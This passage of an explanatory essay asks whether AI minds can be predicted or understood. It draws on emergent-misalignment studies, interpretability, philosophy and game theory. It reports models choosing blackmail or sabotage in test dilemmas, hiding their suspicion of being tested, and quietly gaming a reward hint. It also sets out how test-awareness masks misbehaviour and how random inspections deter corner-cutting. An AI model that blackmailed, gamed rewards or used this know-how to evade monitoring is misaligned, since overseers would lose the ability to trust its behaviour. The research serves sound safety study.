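The effect also varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions an earlier result of 0% for one smaller model, Qwen3-32B. In its own tests, models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more (a correlation of −0.60). A developer who expected good initial alignment to protect a model would be surprised by this, but these models may just be more sensitive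 to any further training.

These rates also need a baseline. For *Position* (2026), researchers trained models on harmless preferences, such as aesthetic ones, and then asked eight of Betley's questions 150 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if another model judged it coherent and gave it a low score for alignment. After the aesthetic training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned by this measure. Another group had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code, so a rate of 5% doesn't show that malicious training data was the cause. The rates near 30% are harder to dismiss, though they come from different models and prompts.

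It is also uncertain how easily models recover from the effect. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred harmless examples to restore good behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in answer length in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. If a similar difference contributed to the quick recovery in Wang's experiments, that recovery is weaker evidence than it seemed that the network had only switched characters.

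A model can also seem to have recovered when it hasn't. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o after training on insecure code mixed with other data. The model was given everyday prompts such as "hey I feel bored", and it showed more misalignment when the prompt also included something related to programming, such as a code template. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation could have declared the model safe too soon.

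### How far good training carries over

The same question arises about training that teaches good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option about 22% of the time. The researchers gave copies of it different extra training, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

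| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test removed only a third of the bad behaviour. This surprised the researchers, since the training most like the test was the natural one to bet on. Training on conversations in which the AI advised other people worked far better with a tenth of the text, even though the AI in those conversations had no temptation to resist. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer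 to fit its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour went back up to 19%.

Training a model on situations close to those in the test also made the test less informative. The training lowered the rate of unethical choices in the dilemmas but did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate came close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on these dilemmas.

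Kutasov and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the original failure. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think that where safety training offered little guidance, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem, even though they were not about blackmail.

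People can use this explanation to predict that a model will be least reliable in situations that its safety training didn't cover and that resemble familiar stories about dangerous AI. But the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

Knowing the fine-tuning data isn't enough to predict a model either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values after pretraining, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Someone who had inspected only the alignment training would have predicted the same values for all of them.

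Improvements do sometimes carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, developed less effective methods for the same benchmarks. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. This suggests that experts have only modest insight into which training will work, though they might have done better with more time.

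All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked. Results in general seem to be worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a limited range of situations. Lindsey wants tools for reading a model's internal activity partly so that researchers can predict what training will do.

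### When a model suspects a test

Researchers obtained all these rates in tests, and a model may behave differently if it suspects that it is in one. Let s be the share of cases in which it suspects a test, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b₂ its rate in the others. Then

overall rate = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 10% of real ones, it will misbehave in 2% of the tests and 18% of the real cases. Now suppose the next version suspects a test in 99% of test cases and is otherwise the same. Its rate in tests falls to 0.2%, which looks like a large improvement, but its rate in real cases is still 18%.

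Researchers could look only at the cases in which the model has no suspicion, but if these make up 1% of 1,000 tests, there are only ten. Even if the model behaves perfectly in all ten, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Those cases are also hard to identify, because a model may not mention its suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found by examining Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity before its release, in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves researchers less to read.

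A test can also make a model look worse than it is. If Claude took the blackmail scenario for a dramatic story, it may have been more willing to blackmail a fictional engineer than a real one. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so that the models couldn't recognize it. The models could still have guessed that they were being tested.

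Tests can still be useful despite these problems. Developers could use them to forecast how often a behaviour will occur in real use, write the forecast down, and then check it against records of what the model does for its users. If the forecasts are consistently too low, developers can correct for that, at least until they change the model or it gets better at detecting tests.

### Would it help if fewer minds were possible?

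To find out why a forecast failed, we can ask whether it would have succeeded if there were fewer possible minds. We would still fail to predict a stronger chess player's exact moves, because the difficulty comes from the gap in skill. A system that suspects it is being tested would also still be hard to forecast, even if very few minds were possible, because the problem only requires one system that can tell tests from real use.

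Emergent misalignment is an especially clear case. At the coarsest level, there were only two possible outcomes. Training on insecure code would make the model misbehave elsewhere, or it wouldn't, and people generally expected the wrong one. The vast number of possible networks does little to explain an error about two alternatives. The more likely cause is a mistaken theory of how training generalizes. Kutasov's results are similar, since the researchers had only a handful of datasets to compare and still had to train models to learn which would work best.

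The size of the space does make prediction harder in one way. Many possible networks fit the same training data, and without a theory of which one training will produce, a forecaster has too many candidates to choose from. But that theory could ignore most of the space, because it would only have to describe what training tends to produce.

Developers could measure how much of the difficulty of prediction comes from the training itself by training ten copies of a model in the same way, with different random seeds, and asking people to forecast how the copies will behave in unfamiliar situations. If seven copies behave well and three badly, the training doesn't determine how a copy will behave, and without examining each copy, no one can do better than forecast a 30% chance of bad behaviour. If all ten behave badly and the forecasters expected the opposite, the training produced a consistent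 result and the forecasters' theory was wrong.

The existing evidence mostly suggests that people failed to predict emergent misalignment because their theory was wrong. The effect is fairly regular, since it has appeared in several model families and after training on several subjects. People who know about it can now expect something similar from other narrow training on bad examples. Chance probably also plays some part. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports results from training each model with two random seeds, and separately classifies models that showed a significant effect with only one seed.

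A poor theory can improve, but Pachocki doesn't expect a satisfactory one soon. He also says that as systems become more capable, the results of large training runs become harder to interpret and the systems face situations less and less like their training. Forecasts of their behaviour could therefore get worse over the next few years, even though the number of possible minds won't change.

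## Test whether a system's concepts can be put into human terms

Zhou and colleagues could forecast which questions a language model would get right, and their forecasts would have been just as good if the model had used methods nobody could describe. So people can predict a mind without understanding it. A stricter test is whether people can translate the patterns inside the system into human concepts. Long before anyone could look inside a language model, philosophers argued about whether translation could fail completely.

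### The lion and the bat

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gives no argument for this, but just before it he describes how people who arrive in a country with entirely strange traditions may not understand the inhabitants, even if they master the language.

The remark therefore seems to be about sharing a way of life. Visitors to a foreign country might translate every word of a conversation and still not see why one person took offence and the other laughed. A lion's life is stranger to us than any foreigner's, though a lion that talked about hunger might be fairly easy to follow. A chatbot learned to talk from us, but it has never been hungry and perhaps shares less of our way of life than a lion does.

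Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about bats concerns experience. He wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Bats find insects by shrieking and listening for the echoes. Nagel says he can try to imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in his mouth, but he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does.

Nagel's argument doesn't rule out prediction or explanation. He even hoped that people could develop ways to describe the structure of an experience to someone who can't have it, such as sight to a person blind from birth. But he also concluded, more broadly, that there may be facts humans could never grasp, however long our species lasted, because our minds can't form the necessary concepts.

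### Davidson's closet and Nagel's nine-year-olds

In the same year, Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable. Suppose explorers meet creatures that exchange clicks. If the explorers can't interpret any of the clicks, then by Davidson's argument they have no reason to call the clicks a language rather than a noise like purring.

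Davidson thought this was too quick, so he examined what people mean when they say that different minds have different conceptual schemes. Sometimes they mean that each scheme organizes the world in its own way. Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it. If other creatures arrange the same shirts and shoes as we do, we can start translating with their words for shirts and shoes.

Others say that each scheme fits the evidence in its own way. Davidson replied that a scheme that fits all the evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be true but untranslatable. He doubted that we understand truth apart from translation. We explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that snow is white, which also translates the sentence.

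Davidson illustrates a smaller failure with a friend who sees a ketch sail by and calls it a "yawl", a similar boat with its second mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. We can consider these explanations only because we agree with the friend about so much else, such as boats, masts and the sea.

Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Gödel's theorem or general relativity. If everyone were like that, a philosopher who followed Davidson's reasoning would wrongly conclude that nothing was beyond their understanding. Nagel thinks that other beings could understand things we never can, just as we understand things those people never can.

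The example makes it hard to deny that some concepts could be out of our reach. But the failure it describes is partial, since nine-year-olds understand most of what adults say. They also have evidence that adults know something they don't, because the bridges adults build stay up. So neither philosopher gives us a reason to expect that all of an AI's concepts will be beyond us, though both leave open that some will be, with the number depending on the AI.

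### Useful talk without a shared language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine that Bob, on Earth, receives radio messages from Alice, an extraterrestrial who shares no language with him. They ask whether he can get her to help him solve a problem that is too hard for his own computer.

Alice has to be willing to help in some language, meaning that whatever she and Bob have already sent each other, some efficient partner would get the right answer from her at least two thirds of the time. This excludes an Alice who knows the answers but secretly tosses a coin before each message and reverses her answer if it lands heads, because Bob could never learn the answers from her.

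Bob tries different interpreters, which are programs that turn his questions into messages and Alice's replies into answers. Suppose he wants to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. With one interpreter, Alice's reply reads "53 and 152". He multiplies them, gets 8,056 and discards that interpreter. With a later one, it reads "83 and 97", which is right. He has his answer, though he still doesn't know what most of her words mean.

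Many problems have no answer that Bob can check in one step, such as whether the first player can force a win in a complicated game. Bob can then use an interactive proof, in which he asks Alice random questions that are very likely to expose a false claim. This works for a large class of problems called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan prove that the same Bob can solve these problems with any Alice who is sufficiently powerful and helpful. Any other Alice, even a deceitful one, will mislead him at most a third of the time.

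For problems outside PSPACE, Bob cannot check Alice's answers. If Alice's language could be any efficient recoding of a language she might have spoken, then for every strategy Bob could follow, some version of Alice would mislead him even though she would help someone else.

Even when the method works, it can be hopelessly slow. The time grows exponentially with the length of the interpreter Bob needs:

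| Length of interpreter | Interpreters of that length | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

Juba and Sudan show that Bob can't avoid this kind of delay, on the standard assumption that PSPACE problems have no fast solution. As with the limit on prediction errors, the difficulty comes from the length of the description Bob lacks. The set of possible languages is infinite in every row of the table, yet the search takes minutes in one row and far longer than the age of the universe in another. Bob could skip the search if somebody gave him a dictionary. Chatbots in effect come with one because they learned our languages in training, but nobody has a dictionary for the patterns inside them.

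Success in this sense also doesn't require correct translation. If Alice always used "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, she and Bob might still have a conversation that made perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan accept that Bob must count this as a success, since he can't detect the misunderstanding.

### Working out one mind's concept from another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concept is certain to translate into another's. They consider two agents who explain what they observe with latent variables, which they don't observe directly. A doctor, for example, might explain a fever and a rash by measles. Agents can make the same predictions with quite different latent variables, so they can agree about the world without sharing concepts.

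Call two parts of the world X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent variable Λ. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever his is, under three conditions:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂.
2. Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. For Alice, this means P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
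3. Alice could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets the conditions on Alice's side is a natural latent. It carries over because anything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ, must pass through Bob's variable.

For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin. Alice watches five tosses (X₁), Bob watches five others (X₂), and each infers the kind of coin from the majority. Each is wrong 0.9% of the time, so they reach the same conclusion in 98.3% of cases.

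The kind of coin is not quite a natural latent here, because five tosses leave a little doubt about it. The uncertainty is 1 bit before any tosses, the same as for a fair coin toss, and 0.043 bits on average after five. Wentworth and Lorell prove that small failures of the third condition cause only small failures of translation, at most twice as large in this case. So if Bob has any latent variable that explains why his tosses resemble Alice's, knowing its value leaves at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. This holds even if Bob has never thought about bias and believes that the coins are cheerful or gloomy.

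Now suppose that Alice's latent variable is "the kind of coin, and how my first toss landed". It still accounts for the connection between the two sets of tosses, and her predictions are the same as before. But Bob can't recover how her first toss landed. If he knows only the kind of coin, his best guess will be wrong one time in ten. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, only natural latents are guaranteed to carry over to everyone in Bob's position.

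The guarantee also depends on how much evidence there is. If the two kinds of coin land heads 55% and 45% of the time, the majority of five tosses indicates the wrong kind 41% of the time, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. With 1,001 tosses, the error rate falls below one in 1,000. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin could have any bias, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair.

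Temperature is probably a natural latent for a gas, since a thermometer in any part of it gives almost the same reading. Many human concepts may work in a similar way, which would explain why a child can learn a word like "dog" from a few examples. But not every part of the world has a natural latent, and the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, so it may not apply where an AI predicts much better than we do, which is where we would most like its help.

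### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a test of that case. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported trying to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to others. At each step t, they recorded the network's activity along the preferred line, z⁺, and along a rejected line, z⁻. They then looked for a simple direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that satisfied

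v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Activity in the direction v had to be at least as high when AlphaZero followed the plan it preferred as when it followed the alternative. Each direction that met this condition was a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts could be meaningless, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned the concept and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if the earlier version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

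To test for novelty, the researchers compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between strong human players. They kept a concept if the main activity patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This is a reasonable measure, but it can't show that no human has ever had the idea.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied those positions along with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others. With so few players and positions, practice or luck could explain part of the gain.

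The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a definition, much as Wittgenstein thought people learn many of their words. So a person can learn a concept from a machine before anyone has put it into human terms. This counts against the idea that concepts missing from human practice must be beyond human understanding. The result shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share, because the researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to a weaker network.

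### Turning a language model's activity into text

Language models allow a more direct approach, because a model can write descriptions of its own activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder. It works on an activation, the list of numbers at one layer of the model as it processes one piece of text:

1. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a description of it.
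2. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The verbalizer produced nonsense at first because it had never received an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text the model had been reading.

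They score the method by the fraction of variance explained. Let h be an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Then

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 30, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. A small part of the variance could matter a great deal to what the model does, so explaining 60% to 80% of the variance doesn't mean that the text captures 60% to 80% of the model's thoughts.

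To test whether the two copies had invented a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also contain information about what the model will do. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

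In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed what the model believed about its reward.

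The method has also helped researchers find faulty training examples. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

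But the verbalizer also makes things up. When the model read about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring points in the text. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they could check those against the text itself. For claims about what the model believes, they had to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the descriptions mention testing more often during real tests.

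Another method, the Jacobian lens, finds activity that makes a model more likely to produce particular words later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that picked up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

### How much of the mechanism people understand

Reading what a model represents differs from explaining how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full explanation, in which researchers would break a network into understandable parts and describe how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had shifted much of its effort to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. It did so partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and partly because newer models leave more of their thinking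 unwritten, which makes it more urgent to have tools that inspect their activity directly. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

Some researchers are still optimistic about explaining mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that many neurons only seemed to have several unrelated jobs because researchers had poor tools and studied badly designed networks. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

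Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Even if the percentages hold up, we could know what each neuron does without knowing how they all work together, just as we could list everyone's job in a city without understanding its economy.

Plausible explanations can also be worthless. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without allowing for coincidences, so it found some whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. If 10,000 spots each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 100 will look significant.

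Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, that are as convincing as their explanations of trained networks. Researchers can guard against this by applying the same method to an untrained network. If the explanations look just as good, researchers have learned little about the trained one.

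### Looking for concepts that people lack

Pierucci and colleagues object that most of these methods could hardly have found anything but human concepts. To find deception in a model, a researcher collects examples of it, labels them and looks for a matching pattern. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can name what it found. After thousands of such searches, we should expect a long list of familiar concepts, whatever else the model contains.

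The objection also applies to natural language autoencoders, although they don't need labeled concepts. They started from English summaries, and everything they recover has to pass through text. The variance they fail to explain could be noise, fine detail or concepts without names, and the score doesn't distinguish these.

A network could plausibly use distinctions we have no words for. People can smell far more odours than they can name, and networks have learned maps of odours that predict how people and other animals respond to them. In other experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for completing a task together. Unfamiliar concepts may therefore be most likely in systems that learn from unusual sensors or mainly from one another.

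Pierucci and colleagues call a representation with no adequate human counterpart a xeno-representation, and propose three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same pattern repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing the pattern changes what the model computes or does.
- The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, while the pattern itself stays stable.

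The second criterion requires an experiment, since a pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is some result, the test is whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that researchers set a pattern's strength themselves instead of waiting for it to vary. Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the share of texts whose first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a" from 5% to 30%. If equally large changes in random directions leave the share at 5%, the effect is specific to that pattern. Pierucci and colleagues use a similar example and note that such a regularity is strange but easy to describe.

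A better candidate would be a pattern that is harder to name. One might respond to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception to a legal rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. "An expectation gets overturned" is a fair first translation. To test it, researchers could ask people to use that label to predict whether the pattern will be active in 100 new passages, half of which activate it. A score of 95 correct would mean that the label is nearly adequate, and a score of 50 that it is useless. A score of 70 would suggest that the model's distinction is somewhat different from the one the label describes.

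These criteria also partly answer Davidson's question about the clicks. Evidence that a pattern reliably tracks something, and that the model uses the pattern, would be a reason to call it a representation even if nobody could translate it.

So far, nobody has confirmed a candidate. Pierucci and colleagues call their examples hypothetical, and they propose a research programme without reporting any discoveries. The third criterion will also be hard to establish, because people may fail to interpret a pattern only because they haven't yet looked in the right way. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded both to the letters "iy" and to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until researchers followed the neuron through training and saw that it responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to the full phrase.

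## Two minds that try to predict each other

A neuron that responds to "do it yourself" will keep responding to it after researchers discover this, but a mind that learns what someone expects of it may do something else. When two minds try to predict each other, each prediction can make the other wrong. This gives some support to the claim that minds can't know one another, but that support doesn't depend on how many minds are possible.

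### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, choosing heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose neither chooses at random and both predict correctly. If Ben is going to play heads, Ann foresees it and plays heads too. But Ben foresees that, so he would play tails. At least one of them must have predicted wrongly or failed to act on a correct prediction.

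The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. At this equilibrium, each plays heads with probability 1/2. If Ann played heads 60% of the time, Ben could always play tails and win 60% of the rounds. At the equilibrium, each can know the other's strategy exactly and still guess the next coin right only half the time. But they can predict totals well. Over 1,000 rounds, Ann can be about 95% sure that Ben will play heads between 469 and 531 times.

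This unpredictability requires only two minds, and greater intelligence doesn't remove it. By Vinge's principle, a weaker player can't foresee a stronger player's moves, but here the stronger player can't foresee the weaker one's either. A child who chooses moves by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against a superintelligence, unless the superintelligence can foresee how the coin will land.

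People can use this when they check on an AI. Suppose an AI gains 1 point by cutting a corner unnoticed and loses 9 if someone catches it. If inspectors check a random 10% of its tasks, cutting corners gains it 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average. If they check more than 10%, the AI loses points on average by cutting corners, however clever it is, as long as it can't tell which tasks they will check.

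The players could also try to predict each other by simulation, but if Ann's program runs Ben's and Ben's runs Ann's, neither ever finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

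For any method of predicting the next move, there is a strategy that defeats it by always doing what the method considers less likely, as Nachbar (1996) notes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. This is consistent with the limit on mistakes for weighted majority, which covers only minds on the list of candidates. In the earlier example, the four candidates accept every offer, refuse every offer, alternate, or refuse only the first. A contrarian is not on that list. The method predicts an acceptance, so the contrarian refuses. It then predicts a refusal, and the contrarian accepts. It predicts another acceptance, the contrarian refuses again, and no candidates are left.

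### Must minds that predict each other be identical?

Yampolskiy remarks that if two minds could predict each other perfectly, they would have to be identical and have no free will. The part about free will follows from his definition, which ties free will to being unpredictable. The part about identity is false, as two short programs show:

- In round n, Odd announces 2n − 1 and forecasts that Even will announce 2n.
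- In round n, Even announces 2n and forecasts that Odd will announce 2n − 1.

Every forecast is right, and each program contains a correct model of what the other announces, but the two never announce the same number. They could even have each other's full text, although two books can't quote each other in full. This is possible because a program can reconstruct its own text, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Wyeth and colleagues use this theorem to give several programs access to one another's text.

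Just before the remark, Yampolskiy suggests that two minds understand each other if they give similar outputs for the same inputs. By that standard, perfect understanding would make them behave alike. But one mind can predict another without behaving like it, as when a woman knows that her husband will order the fish and orders the soup herself. If two minds could predict each other perfectly, each could imitate the other, and they would be equals without being the same, in the sense that neither could produce an answer that the other couldn't work out.

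Odd and Even don't react to their forecasts. For minds that do, let a be Ann's choice and b Ben's, and let f and g be the rules by which each replies to what they expect of the other. Both can be right only if

a = f(b) and b = g(a)

In matching pennies, Ann wants her choice to match Ben's and Ben wants the choices to differ, so there is no solution without randomness. Now suppose their phone call drops, and each wants to ring back if the other waits and to wait if the other rings. There are two solutions, since either can ring while the other waits. In both, they predict each other perfectly while doing different things.

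Being identical would make this harder. Two copies of one program in exactly the same circumstances would both ring and find the line busy, or both wait. Yampolskiy's remark is therefore right only in that minds that react to predictions must fit together in a particular way to predict each other perfectly. But even when a solution exists, they may not reach it, because the two equations don't determine whether Ann or Ben should ring.

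### A grain of truth

Players who meet repeatedly can learn about each other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that their forecasts will become accurate in the long run under these assumptions:

1. They play the same game forever, and everyone sees every move.
2. Each player knows their own payoffs and chooses the best strategy given their beliefs.
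3. They update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
4. Each gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. This is called a grain of truth.

Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. "Accurate" here means that the players learn the right probabilities, so someone whose opponent chooses moves by tossing a coin learns only that the coin is fair.

The theorem covers opponents who learn and react because a strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of moves. Suppose Ben's strategy is deterministic and Ann initially gives it a weight of one in a million. If she predicts his moves by weighted majority, she will be wrong at most 19 times, however much he reacts to her.

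The difficult assumption is the grain of truth, which requires each player's beliefs to include what the other actually does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a case where it holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some chosen round, or until someone defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so the assumption holds. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

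### When nobody expects the best reply

Nachbar shows how this can go wrong in matching pennies, where Ann wins if the pennies match and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. Both think "always heads" is likelier than "always tails", so Ann opens with heads and Ben with tails. Ann then sees Ben's tails and switches to tails for good, while Ben sees Ann's heads and stays with tails, so Ann wins every round from the second on.

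Ben has now seen one head followed by only tails. That rules out both fixed strategies, so he concludes that Ann is tossing a coin. Against a coin, tails is as good as heads, so he has no reason to change and may go on losing forever. Each made the best choice given their beliefs, but each did so by replying to the opponent's first move, a strategy the opponent had ruled out from the start.

Considering more strategies doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar's theorem is about two-player games repeated forever, in which neither player has a strategy that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The players consider a "neutral" set of strategies. Roughly, such a set treats players and moves alike and includes trivial variations, such as swapping heads and tails. It also contains a deterministic strategy for every one that randomizes, making only moves the random one might have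 made. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let them learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find their best replies in it. In matching pennies, this is true however patient they are.

In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that, in many games, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. The theorem shows only that players may fail to learn, since they could start with beliefs that happen to fit. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to more general conditions. But Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach an equilibrium in an important class of games. This class includes coordination games, in which players gain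 by fitting their choices together, as Ann and Ben do after the dropped call.

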